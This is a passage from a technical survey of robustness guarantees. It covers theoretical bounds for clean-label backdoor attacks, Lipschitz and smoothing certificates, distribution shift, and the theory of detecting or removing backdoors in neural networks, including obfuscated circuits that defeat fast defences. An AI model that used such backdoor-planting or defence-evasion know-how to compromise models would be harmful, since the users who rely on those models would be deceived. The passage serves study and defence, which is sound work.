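So far the attacker has changed labels, but in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), every training label is correct. A fraction $\alpha$ of the examples in one target class carry a trigger, and no examples in other classes do. The attack succeeds if the trained network assigns triggered inputs from every class to the target class.

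For clean inputs, a bound of the usual kind still holds. With high probability, every network of a given width and depth satisfies

$$\text{err}_P \;\le\; \frac{4-2\alpha}{1-\alpha}\;\hat{L} \;+\; O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right),$$

where $\hat{L}$ is its error on the $N$ training examples, including the altered ones. The proof sets the altered examples aside and applies a standard bound to the rest, which are an ordinary sample from each class. If $\alpha$ is 10%, a training error of 1% gives a bound of 4.2% plus the sampling term. The factor is 4 even when $\alpha$ is zero, so most of it comes from the proof and not from the trigger.

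The mixture argument no longer covers the backdoor. It applies to triggered inputs of the target class, but the target label is correct for those. Triggered inputs of the other classes have probability zero in training, so the training data alone don't determine how the network treats them. To get a bound, Yu and colleagues compare the network $F$ trained on the altered data with a network $G$ trained on clean data, and impose three conditions.

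First, $G$ must give the target class an average probability of at most $\varepsilon$ on triggered inputs whose true class is the target. Otherwise $F$ could fit the altered examples using their ordinary features, without learning to use the trigger.

The second condition allows the displacement to differ between inputs, but no set of displacements may be more than $\lambda$ times as likely in the other classes as in the target class. This is a density-ratio condition on the triggers rather than on the inputs. If every input gets the same displacement, $\lambda$ is 1.

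Finally, the amount by which $F$'s score for the target class exceeds $G$'s must be nearly the same, to within $\tau$ on average, whether the networks receive the displaced input or the displacement alone. This means that what $F$ has learned beyond $G$ must depend on the trigger and hardly at all on the input it is added to.

Let $q$ be the probability of the target class, so that $\rho = \alpha q$ is the altered share of the whole training set. Let $R$ be the average cross-entropy loss on the training set and $\mathcal{R}$ the Rademacher complexity of the networks' scores on the target class. Under the three conditions, with probability close to $1-\delta$ for large $N$, the share of triggered inputs that $F$ does *not* assign to the target class is at most

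$$2\lambda\left(\frac{2R + 4\mathcal{R}}{\rho} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{N\rho}} + \frac{\tau}{q} + \varepsilon\right) + 2\tau + 2(\lambda-1)\,q.$$

The factor of $1/\rho$ appears again, and the extra conditions add more terms. With 50,000 examples, ten equally likely classes, $\rho = 1\%$, $\delta = 5\%$, $\lambda = 1$, and $\varepsilon = \tau = 0.01$, the bound is 0.41 even if the training loss and the complexity are zero. A training loss of only 0.001 adds another 0.4. The bound is useful mainly for showing which quantities matter.

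Yu and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant to work out how small $\tau$ can be. They assume that the networks' class scores have Lipschitz constant $L$, and that the displacements of any two inputs differ by at most $k$. They also assume that a simple pattern separating the altered examples from the rest reliably affects the difference between $F$ and $G$, with a constant $c$ for the strength of the effect. The resulting limit on $\tau$ contains the term $2(c + 4L)k$. The training data show the network's response only to the displacements in the altered examples, and the Lipschitz condition extends this response to similar displacements on other inputs. With $c = 1$, $L = 5$ and $k = 0.01$, the term is 0.42, which is far too large for the bound above. If the displacement is the same for every input, $k$ is zero and the limit no longer depends on $L$.

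A small Lipschitz constant therefore limits how much a small change to the input can change a model's output, but it also makes any response the model has learned to a trigger carry over to similar triggers.

### From linear models to deep networks

The mixture inequality holds for any model, including a deep network. The other results depend on assumptions that are harder to transfer to deep networks. Yu and colleagues' theorem covers ReLU networks of any fixed width and depth, but they verify the assumption about simple patterns only for linear functions and increasing functions of linear functions. They also describe their conditions as quite complicated, and the bounds do not account for how training proceeds.

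Several experiments on deep networks are consistent with the qualitative predictions. Flynn and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 network on two classes of CIFAR-10 with 5% of the examples altered. Averaged over 25 runs, clean accuracy rose with the strength of the training trigger, while the trigger's success rate peaked and then fell, as the linear theory predicts. Wang and colleagues also altered 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data for a ResNet. As the trigger's strength rose thirtyfold, the share of triggered images that got the altered label rose from 51% to 99%, and clean accuracy from 82% to 93%. In a translation model, a trigger word produced the attacker's chosen output over 96% of the time, and the standard measure of translation quality fell by only 0.3%.

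The numerical estimates don't transfer nearly as well. For a class of networks with a VC dimension of a million, Manoj and Blum's formula requires about 10 million altered examples to reach a 90% success rate. The ResNet needed about 2,500. Real networks evidently learn a consistent trigger from far fewer examples than a bound over the whole class requires, presumably because training favours simple patterns and a fixed displacement is very simple. A developer therefore can't use these formulas to calculate how many altered examples would be harmless.

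Gaussian models also treat the features as fixed. Wang and colleagues note that the input in their theory could be a network's internal representation instead of the raw image or text. But a deep network learns its representation from the same altered data, so the trigger can change the features as well as the classifier on top of them. The displacement between clean and triggered inputs may then grow during training, even if it starts small, and the clean data may not keep the density that the theorem assumes.

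## Do real networks and real data meet the conditions?

Every ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant, so it always meets the continuity condition for some constant, but a guarantee also requires proof that the constant is small. The density condition is harder to meet. For photographs represented as pixels, a useful lower bound on the density almost certainly does not exist.

### Bounding a network's Lipschitz constant

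The usual upper bound, as mentioned earlier, multiplies the largest factors by which the layers can stretch their inputs. In a ReLU network, only the weight matrices stretch anything. If $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which a matrix $W$ lengthens any vector, a network with $K$ layers satisfies

$$L_h \;\le\; \|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\cdots\|W_K\|.$$

The product of the layers' largest stretches is easy to compute and is always a valid upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. It is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most, which is rarely true. Take a linear network with 50 very wide layers of independent random weights, scaled so that each layer preserves the length of a typical vector. Each layer's largest stretch is about 2, so the product is $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, but the constant of the whole network is only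 about 12. Trained weights are not random, but the same kind of misalignment makes the product too large for trained networks as well.

Searching for steep slopes gives a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant, since the constant is at least as large as any slope found. The upper and lower bounds can differ by many orders of magnitude.

Closing the gap is hard because of the ReLU units. Wherever the same units are active, the network is linear and its slope is easy to calculate. But $s$ units can be on or off in up to $2^s$ combinations, and the steepest slope may occur in any of them. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularity of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the exact computation is NP-hard even for two layers, so probably no method is fast for every network.

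The same difficulty affects verification, which means proving that a network's output stays within some limit over a whole region of inputs. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 50 inputs, 200 hidden units and 10 outputs. This network has 12,000 weights, so one pass of a fast verifier takes roughly 12,000 multiplications, while an exact verifier might have to split on all 200 units and examine $2^{200}$ cases. The fast verifier avoids this by replacing each ReLU with a looser rule. If the only known bounds on a unit's input are −1 and 1, the rule allows any output from 0 to 0.5 when the input is 0, although the true output is 0. As a result, the verifier may fail to certify a true statement, though it never certifies a false one.

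### Transformers

Standard self-attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different positions in a text, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Each position outputs a weighted average of the vectors at all positions, and the weight on each vector grows exponentially with its dot product with the vector at the output position.

Dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Consider three positions with the one-dimensional vectors 0, $s$ and $-s$. The first position gives all three equal attention weight and outputs 0. If we move its vector slightly away from 0, the attention weights shift towards $s$ or $-s$, and the output changes at the rate $(1 + 2s^2)/3$. This rate is 67 for $s = 10$ and 6,667 for $s = 100$, and it grows without limit as $s$ increases. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proved the general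 result. It also proposed a version that replaces the dot product with a negative squared distance and has a finite constant, given some restrictions on the learned weights.

Ordinary attention also has a finite constant on inputs of limited length, and transformers usually normalise the vectors before each attention layer. But a finite constant can be too large to be useful. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) enforced a bound on the constant throughout training by limiting the norms of the weight matrices. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 predicted 21% of the next tokens in internet text correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, they had to let the bound rise to $10^{264}$. The network's actual constant is presumably far smaller, but nobody knows its value,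 so a guarantee has to use the bound.

### Replacing the constant with an estimate

Since certified constants are so large, some researchers use the slopes they observe on data. *TRACE* (Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much the average loss on the original distribution changes when a developer replaces a model with one trained on shifted data, such as images from a hospital's new scanners. The bound adds up the generalisation gaps of both models, the average difference between their outputs on the new inputs, and a shift term. The shift term multiplies the Wasserstein distance between the old and new inputs by a Lipschitz constant for each model's loss.

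Anjidani and colleagues replace each constant with the 99th percentile of the loss's slope over held-out examples. The bound is then valid only if this percentile is at least as large as the true constant. The true constant is the steepest slope anywhere, so a percentile of observed slopes can at most equal it. In the model with fifty spikes, the slope is zero on 99.995% of inputs, so the percentile would be 0, while the constant is two million. Anjidani and colleagues acknowledge that the percentile is a proxy, and the resulting bound is best read as an estimate.

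The bound is also loose. In the seven synthetic runs listed, it is between 34 and 131 times the true change in loss. The ratios reported for shifted photographs and paintings are much lower, from 5.6 to 29.8, but they don't measure how tight the bound is. Each is a rescaled score divided by the change in classification error in percentage points (for example, $42.74/5.82 = 7.34$). The score leaves out several terms of the bound and has different units from the error.

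The method did well at ranking. Among 20 candidate replacements for an image classifier, a simplified score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the harm each would do on the original data. A standard baseline, the model's confidence in its answers, did nearly as well, with a correlation of −0.87. The Wasserstein distance hardly varied between the candidates, so the ranking came almost entirely from the difference in outputs. The result therefore supports comparing two models' outputs before replacing one with the other, but provides little evidence about the Lipschitz term.

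### A missing term in two certificates

Gokavarapu and colleagues insist on a certified constant for the model. They assume covariate shift, so that the rule connecting inputs to labels stays the same, and a Wasserstein distance of at most $\rho$. Their bound is then

$$\text{loss on } Q \;\le\; \text{loss on } P + \rho\,L_\ell\,L_h,$$

where $L_\ell$ is the loss function's own constant. The additive bound derived earlier contained a further constant for the true function, and this one does not.

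For example, suppose odd multiples of 0.001 have label 0 and even multiples have label 1. Under $P$, 99% of inputs are odd multiples, and under $Q$, 99% are even. A model that always outputs 0 has $L_h = 0$ and an average absolute error of 1% on $P$, so the bound on its error under $Q$ is 1%. Its actual error under $Q$ is 99%, although the inputs moved by less than 0.001 on average.

The proof wrongly compares the losses at two inputs using the label probabilities at only one of them. The proof in *TRACE* makes the same error. Both results hold if every input keeps its original label when it is perturbed. Otherwise, the bound needs a limit on how fast the label probabilities change as the input changes, which nobody can compute from the model.

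Gokavarapu and colleagues also suggest deriving a local Lipschitz constant from a verifier's output. If the verifier proves that the model's output varies by at most $a$ over a region containing a ball of radius $r$, they take $a/r$ as the constant. This does not work, because a function can be very steep without varying much overall. The spiked model's output varies by 1 over an interval of radius 0.5, which would give a constant of 2 instead of two million. Their main bound doesn't depend on this step, since the product of the layer norms is a valid substitute, but the size of that product is again a problem. Their worked example of a shift uses a linear function of one variable, whose constant is its slope, so it doesn't show how tight the bound would be for a network.

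### Using the whole growth curve

A single constant describes how fast the loss can grow over the shortest distances. Over longer distances, the loss usually grows more slowly because outputs are bounded or layers saturate. *Concave Certificates* therefore uses a curve, $\Delta(t)$, the most the loss can rise when an input moves by up to $t$. A Wasserstein shift can move inputs by different distances, as long as the average distance is at most $\varepsilon$. If $C$ is a concave curve on or above $\Delta$, the average of $C$ over these distances is at most $C$ of the average distance. The expected loss therefore rises by at most $C(\varepsilon)$.

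For the spiked model and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the Lipschitz bound on the rise was about 20,000. The curve climbs to 1 within half a millionth and stays there, so the new bound is 1. A bound of 1 still guarantees nothing for outputs between 0 and 1, but this model can in fact be wrong by 1 everywhere.

The curves combine layer by layer, and they improve on the usual Lipschitz bound most for normalisation layers. Such a layer rescales a vector with $n$ entries to a length of at most $\sqrt{n}$, and a small constant $c$ in the formula prevents division by zero. For $n = 768$ and $c = 0.00001$, the layer's Lipschitz constant is 316, so if the input moves by 1, the usual bound on the output's movement is 316. But two outputs can't be more than 55.4 apart, because each has length at most $\sqrt{768}$, and the curve gives a bound of 54.6.

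For linear layers, ReLU units and the cross-entropy loss, the curve is the same straight line as the Lipschitz bound, so the layer-by-layer method does not improve on that bound for an ordinary ReLU classifier. The paper's regression test used a network with two inputs and two layers of 16 saturating units, with shifts of up to 0.001. The new certificate was clearly tighter than the Lipschitz bound in that test, but the network was very small, and saturating units are the favourable case for the method.

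### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing imposes a Lipschitz constant from outside the network, so we don't have to measure the network's own. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and outputs the most frequent answer.

The earlier formula for a shifted Gaussian explains why this helps. Suppose the network gives the top answer on a fraction $p_A$ of the noisy copies. Moving the input by $r$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $r/\sigma$ standard deviations, so the fraction of other answers can rise from $1 - p_A$ to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(1-p_A) + r/\sigma)$. As long as this is below one half, the top answer stays the same. If $p_B$ is an upper limit on the frequency of the runner-up, the same argument gives the general certified radius, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified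 Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*:

$$R \;=\; \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.64. At $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, it is 1.16. The number of samples also limits the radius, because we estimate $p_A$ from them. Even if the network gives the same answer on all of 100,000 noisy copies, we can only conclude with 99.9% confidence that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 1.9.

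The fraction of noisy copies that the network gives a particular answer has a Lipschitz constant of at most $0.4/\sigma$, however irregular the network is. For the $\sigma = 0.5$ used here, that is 0.8. Averaging the spiked model's output over noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ almost removes the spikes and gives about 0.000025 over most of the interval.

The drawback is that the network has to be accurate on noisy inputs. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise has a length of about 28, more than 40 times the certified radius of 0.64. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images and certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. A radius of 0.5 is small for ImageNet images,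 which contain about 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1. An attacker who spreads the change evenly can alter each number by only 0.0013, a third of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

### Smoothing against distribution shift

Kumar and colleagues extended smoothing from single inputs to whole distributions. Their model adds noise once and gives one answer. If each input keeps its label and the Wasserstein distance is at most $\varepsilon$, its accuracy falls by at most

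$$\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right).$$

This is the total variation formula from earlier, with the shift measured in units of $\sigma$. The formula is concave in the distance, so the averaging argument from the concave certificates applies here too. For $\varepsilon = \sigma/2$, accuracy falls by at most 19.7 percentage points, so a model with 90% accuracy on $P$ keeps at least 70.3%. The guarantee needs no assumption about the network. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, computing it from 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds.

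Doubling every red value in an image moves it a long way in pixel space but changes only one of a colour shift's three parameters, so Kumar and colleagues add noise to those parameters instead of to the pixels. In one variant, the model receives a single randomly chosen colour channel. A colour shift only multiplies that channel by a constant, which normalisation removes, so the certified accuracy is 87.1% for colour shifts of any size.

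Kumar and colleagues also apply the bound to training data altered slightly to make models trained on it fail on clean images. If the alterations have an average length of at most $\varepsilon$, a smoothed model's accuracy on clean images can't be much lower than its accuracy on altered ones. In their experiment the two accuracies were similar, but smoothing reduced both substantially. The method requires shifts that a few additive parameters can describe. Kumar and colleagues name weather patterns and facial expressions among the changes it does not yet cover.

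### The law of robustness

If ordinary networks are steep, the reason might be that they are too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) make this argument in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. Suppose $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions have noisy labels, and a model with $p$ parameters fits them better than the noise should allow. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant must then satisfy

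$$L \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

About $n$ parameters are enough to fit the labels, but a smooth fit needs about $nd$.

The proof assumes isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure. For inputs of length about 1, this means that every function with Lipschitz constant $L$ stays within about $L/\sqrt{d}$ of its average on most inputs. Uniform inputs on a sphere satisfy this, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions. A smooth function is therefore nearly constant on the data, and the chance that it matches the noise in $n$ labels is roughly $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A class with $p$ parameters behaves like about $e^p$ separate functions. By the union bound, one of them is likely to match the noise only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

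For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions, $nd$ is about 150 million. The law gives a minimum constant of about 55 for a model with 50,000 parameters and about 4 for one with 10 million.

Researchers dispute how much this implies for real networks, mainly because the answer depends on which dimension is used. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images with 150,000 values each, so a smooth fit would require about 190 billion parameters. But if the images vary in only about 40 directions and we set $d$ to 40, the requirement falls to about 50 million, fewer than many image classifiers have. Bubeck and Sellke suggest using an effective dimension for real data, but nobody knows which one makes the isoperimetry assumption true.

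The law also gives only a necessary condition. A network with enough parameters can still be as steep as the spiked model, so training has to find a smooth solution. The law assumes that the network fits the noise, so it doesn't apply if a developer stops training before that happens. Finally, the law concerns the steepest slope anywhere, but robustness on typical inputs depends on the slopes near those inputs.

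### Separation between classes

A smooth and accurate classifier can exist only if inputs with different labels are far enough apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured this distance in *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness*. On CIFAR-10, the two closest training images from different classes differ by 0.21 in at least one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Published attacks typically change each value by at most 0.031, so they can't turn an image of one class into an image of another. Classes in the other image datasets they examined were also much farther apart than the usual attacks could reach.

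Separation implies that a robust classifier exists for those images. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and let $D_0(x)$ and $D_1(x)$ be the distances from $x$ to the nearest image of each class. The score

$$g(x) \;=\; \frac{D_0(x) - D_1(x)}{2r}$$

has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/r$. It is at most −1 on images of the first class and at least 1 on images of the second, so its sign can't change within a distance $r$ of any of them. For CIFAR-10, $r$ is about 0.105 and the constant about 9.5.

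So a classifier can be both accurate and robust on these datasets. But $g$ is a nearest-neighbour rule, and nearest-neighbour rules that compare raw pixels classify new photographs poorly. The result shows that a smooth classifier exists, but it does not show that anyone can learn it from the available examples.

Separation between classes in a network's internal features is not enough either. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies a network so steep that a tiny change to the input can move its features any distance along a random line. The paper proves that if a classifier of those features must always choose a class, then for almost every input in at least one class, the attacker has a probability of nearly one half of moving it into another class, however far apart the classes are.

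### Density in pixel space

The guarantee at every point required the density of $P$ to be at least some $m > 0$ throughout the region of possible inputs. If that region is all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, a fraction $m$ of the probability must be spread uniformly over it. A uniformly random image looks like television static, so with $m = 0.001$, one photograph in a thousand would be static. If a random sample of 1.3 million photographs contains none, $m$ is below about 0.0000023 with 95% confidence, and there is no reason to think it is positive.

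Robust classification also requires an uneven density, because of concentration of measure. *Concave Certificates* restates a theorem that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a small volume. For two classes on a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, with perturbations of up to 0.1, that volume is at most about 15 billionths of the sphere.

Even if the density condition held, the input dimension $d$ would make the guarantee useless. Halving the bound on the largest error requires reducing the mean squared error by a factor of $2^{d+2}$, which is about $10^{925}$ for CIFAR-10 images.

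### Density along a surface

Photographs more plausibly lie near a surface of much lower dimension, with a reasonably even density along it. The dimension can be estimated from nearest neighbours, because on a $k$-dimensional surface, doubling the radius of a small ball multiplies the number of data points in it by about $2^k$. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) reports estimates between 26 and 43 for ImageNet.

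With $k$ in place of $d$, halving the bound on the largest error requires a mean squared error about 270 million times smaller for $k = 26$ and 35 trillion times smaller for $k = 43$. These factors are far smaller than $10^{925}$, but reductions this large are still not achievable. A low dimension also doesn't imply an even density, since some kinds of photograph are far rarer than others.

The guarantee then covers only inputs on the surface, but pixel noise and most adversarial perturbations move images off it. For those images, a developer has to rely on the Lipschitz constants alone.

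### Distance and density for text

Text consists of discrete symbols, so we have to choose a distance. If we count the words that differ, two different texts are at least 1 apart, so every function with outputs between 0 and 1 has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. This condition always holds but guarantees nothing, because changing one word can still change the output from 0 to 1. The true function often has to change that much too. For example, inserting "not" into "The loan was approved" reverses the meaning, so the true function can't have a smaller constant on such sentences.

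Models represent words as vectors called embeddings, which can be close together for near-synonyms and farther apart for words that change the meaning. A small Lipschitz constant is then a sensible requirement, but only to the extent that the embedding reflects what matters for the task. Only finitely many vectors correspond to words, so a guarantee for a whole ball of vectors may cover only one or two words, along with many vectors that no text can produce.

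For text, density becomes the probability of each possible text. The density-ratio bound still applies, but the ratios are enormous. Suppose 0.1% of characters in the training text are typing errors, compared with 1% in use, and errors occur independently. A prompt of 1,000 characters with ten errors is then about 1.3 million times as likely in use as in training. No useful lower bound can hold for the probability of every possible text, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about $10^{94}$ sequences of twenty words, and nearly all of them are nonsense. The certificate of Zhou and colleagues avoids this difficulty by placing its density condition on the random change to the model's internal representation instead of on the text.

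## What can be guaranteed without these conditions?

Developers who can't rely on both continuity and regular density can still get guarantees if the true function has a known structure or if they let the model refuse to answer.

### Correcting a model with its own answers

Suppose the true function is $f(x) = 2x + 1$ on $[0, 1]$, and a suspect model is right everywhere except near $x = 0$, where it outputs 100. A developer who knows only that the true function is linear can find the correct value at 0 without querying the model there. The model outputs 1.8 at 0.4 and 2.6 at 0.8, and the straight line through these two points equals 1 at 0.

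Goldwasser and colleagues, who defined a backdoor as a selection among accurate models, use this idea to remove backdoors without detecting them. The attacker may even choose the input $x^*$ at which the user wants an answer. The method draws a random input $x$ and then a second point $x'$ on the line from $x^*$ through $x$. If $r$ and $r'$ are the distances from $x^*$ to the two points, extrapolating back to $x^*$ gives

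$$\frac{r'\,h(x) - r\,h(x')}{r' - r}.$$

The method repeats this with new random points and outputs the median.

The method draws $x'$ so that, on its own, $x'$ has the same distribution as an ordinary input. The attacker can make the model wrong at $x^*$ and everywhere near it, but the model is right on most ordinary inputs, so most queries return good answers. The theorem assumes that inputs are distributed uniformly over a convex region inside the unit ball. It allows the true labels to differ from a linear function on 1% of inputs, and the model to differ from the labels on another 1%. The method discards pairs of points that are too close together. Each remaining pair then has at most a 32% chance of being affected by these exceptions, which is low enough for the median to be reliable.

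The main drawback is that the theorem requires a much more accurate model in high dimensions. Along a line from $x^*$ to the boundary of a $d$-dimensional region, a random input lies within a fraction $u$ of the full distance with probability $u^d$. For $d = 100$, half of all random points lie between 98.6% and 99.7% of the way to the boundary. If two points are 1% of the full distance apart, extrapolating from them across the other 99% to $x^*$ can multiply the errors in the model's answers by about 200. The typical gap between points shrinks like $1/d$, so the extrapolated error grows in proportion to $d$. To guarantee an error of at most $a$ at every input, the theorem requires the model to be within $a/(20d)$ of the label on 99% of inputs, which is 0.00005 for $a = 0.1$ and $d = 100$.

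If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined version reduces the growth to about $d^{0.9}$. For polynomials of degree $k$, the method queries $k+1$ points on each line, and the error can grow by a factor of order $(dk^2)^k$. For a quadratic in 100 dimensions, this factor is about 160,000.

The correction uses no labelled examples, whereas fitting a linear function from scratch takes at least $d + 1$. But the developer first has to check that the model is accurate. Showing with 95% confidence that it is wrong on at most 1% of inputs takes about 300 error-free tests, so the method saves labels only when $d$ is larger than about 300.

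Another of their methods covers functions of strings of $n$ bits, each 1 or −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of the bits in some subset. Suppose the inputs are uniform, and the labels are close to a function whose non-zero weights are all at least 0.3 in size. If that function and the model each have a mean squared error of at most 0.0025, their weights differ by at most 0.1. Each parity that the function uses then has a weight of at least 0.2 in size in the model, and every other parity has at most 0.1, so a search of the model for large weights returns the same list of parities whatever the attacker did. The developer estimates the weights of these parities from fresh labelled data, which gives a model that is almost certainly unaffected by the backdoor. Shallow decision trees have this structure.

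### Why the input distribution matters

To make $x'$ look like an ordinary input, the developer must know how ordinary inputs are distributed. Suppose they are distributed uniformly in a 100-dimensional ball centred on $x^*$. Choosing $x'$ uniformly along the line would put half the queries within half the radius, a region that holds only $2^{-100}$ of ordinary inputs. An attacker could corrupt that whole region without measurably reducing accuracy.

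Randomised smoothing queries the model only at points near $x^*$. If an attacker has corrupted that whole neighbourhood, the smoothed model is consistently wrong there, and its certificate guarantees only that small perturbations won't change the wrong answer.

A method that worked for every input distribution could not, in general, take less computation than training a new model. A learner with no model could collect a large labelled sample and treat it as the entire population. Since the learner would have the label of every input, they could answer all of the method's queries as an honest model would. The method would then produce a model that is accurate on the sample, and a generalisation bound would extend that accuracy to $P$. Any such method is therefore also a way of learning from random examples, so it can't be much faster than the best algorithm for that task. Goldwasser and colleagues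 take this argument from earlier work by Feldman.

The true function must also have some structure. If every input had an independent random label, the model's answers on other inputs would give no information about the right answer at $x^*$.

### When the trigger is a random input

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, make almost the opposite assumptions. Their attacker chooses the input distribution and the original function $f$, but chance chooses the trigger. The game has four steps:

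1. The attacker picks a distribution and a function $f$ from a known class.
2. A random draw from that distribution becomes the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker picks another function $f^*$ from the class that differs from $f$ at $x^*$ but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must say which.

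The defender can inspect the function completely. With unlimited computing time, the defender's best achievable probability of winning is the larger of one half and $1 - \Theta(V\varepsilon)$, where $V$ is the VC dimension of the class and $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. Defence therefore works reliably only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/V$.

The winning strategy is to relearn the function from a small sample. The defender labels about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs with the function they received, then uses those labels to predict the answer at the given input. With so few examples, there is at least an 80% chance that none falls where $f$ and $f^*$ differ, so the defender is usually learning the original function. They repeat this with new samples and raise an alarm if most of the predictions disagree with the received function's answer.

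The proof gives a failure probability of about $15V\varepsilon$, where $V$ is the VC dimension of the class. For $V = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, that is 1.5%. If $\varepsilon$ is instead one in 10,000, the formula exceeds 1, so there is no guarantee. For $V$ of a million, the formula gives a failure probability below 50% only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 3 in 100 million.

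The guarantee requires the attacker to choose $f$ before seeing the trigger. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on a single string of bits and 0 on all others, so that $V = 1$. An attacker who saw the trigger first could choose an $f$ that outputs 1 at the trigger and an $f^*$ that outputs 1 at some other random string. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 at a random string, together with an unrelated random input, and could only guess.

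Relearning can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn the class of functions. If certain cryptographic assumptions hold, no fast defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, because the attacker can scramble a circuit so that no feasible computation reveals a special case at the trigger. Since neural networks can imitate such circuits, a fast defence for every possible network is unlikely to exist, though ordinary trained networks may be easier to defend.

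Defence can also be much faster than learning. A decision tree asks about one bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If the inputs are uniform, a leaf at depth $k$ receives a fraction $2^{-k}$ of them. Suppose the trigger reaches depth $k$ in $f$ and depth $k^*$ in $f^*$. The two trees then disagree on every input that shares the $k + k^*$ or fewer bits they checked, so

$$2^{-(k+k^*)} \le \varepsilon.$$

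For $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$, the two depths must add up to at least 40. If $f$ has at most 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches depth 20 or more with probability at most $1{,}000 \times 2^{-20}$, or about 0.1%. The trigger is therefore almost certain to reach a deep leaf in $f^*$, and the defender can flag any input that does.

In all these results, the trigger comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs. The results don't cover triggers that move inputs outside the support of that distribution, such as a yellow square that never appears in ordinary photographs.

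### Extrapolating beyond the support

Structure in the true function can also say something about inputs outside the support. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) assumes that the function's directional derivatives over the whole input space stay within the range they have on the support. Applied to first derivatives, this gives a simple bound. Let $x$ lie at a distance $D$ outside the support, and let $x_0$ be the nearest point of the support. Suppose the slope of $f$ in the direction from $x_0$ to $x$ is always between $a$ and $b$ on the support. Adding up the slope along the way gives

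$$f(x_0) + aD \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; f(x_0) + bD.$$

If we know $f(x_0)$ to within $\varepsilon$ and predict the midpoint, the error is at most

$$\varepsilon + \frac{(b-a)\,D}{2}.$$

With slopes between 1 and 3 and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the error is at most 0.12 at a distance of 0.1 and 1.02 at a distance of 1. If the function is linear and its slope is known exactly, $a = b$ and the error doesn't grow with distance. On the support, $D = 0$ and the two bounds are equal. The method can therefore use any existing estimate of $f$ on the support, and it requires no Lipschitz constant for the model.

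Data from $P$ can't confirm that a derivative stays within the same range outside the support, and the bounds depend on which derivative we restrict. For $f(x) = x^2$ with training inputs between 0 and 1, the slope ranges from 0 to 2 on the support. Assuming it stays within that range gives bounds of 1 and 3 at $x = 2$, but the true value is 4. If we instead assume that the second derivative stays within its range on the support, where it is always 2, extrapolation is exact.

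A ReLU network has its own way of extrapolating. It consists of finitely many linear pieces, so along any line away from the data its output eventually becomes a straight line. Suppose a network fits $x^2$ closely between 0 and 1 and continues with slope 2. At $1 + D$ its error is

$$(1 + D)^2 - (1 + 2D) \;=\; D^2,$$

which is 0.01 at a distance of 0.1 and 9 at a distance of 3. Far enough from the data, such a network can be accurate only if the true function is also nearly linear there. Even then, a small error in the slope causes an error that grows in proportion to the distance.

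Additive functions allow a different kind of extrapolation, to new combinations of familiar values. Suppose $f(x_1, x_2) = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2)$, and the training inputs are uniform on the unit square except for the quarter where both coordinates exceed 0.5. New inputs all fall in the missing quarter, so the density ratio is infinite. If the model $h$ is additive too, so is the signed error $e = h - f$. For any new input $(s, t)$ and any $u$ and $v$ below 0.5,

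$$e(s, t) \;=\; e(s, v) + e(u, t) - e(u, v).$$

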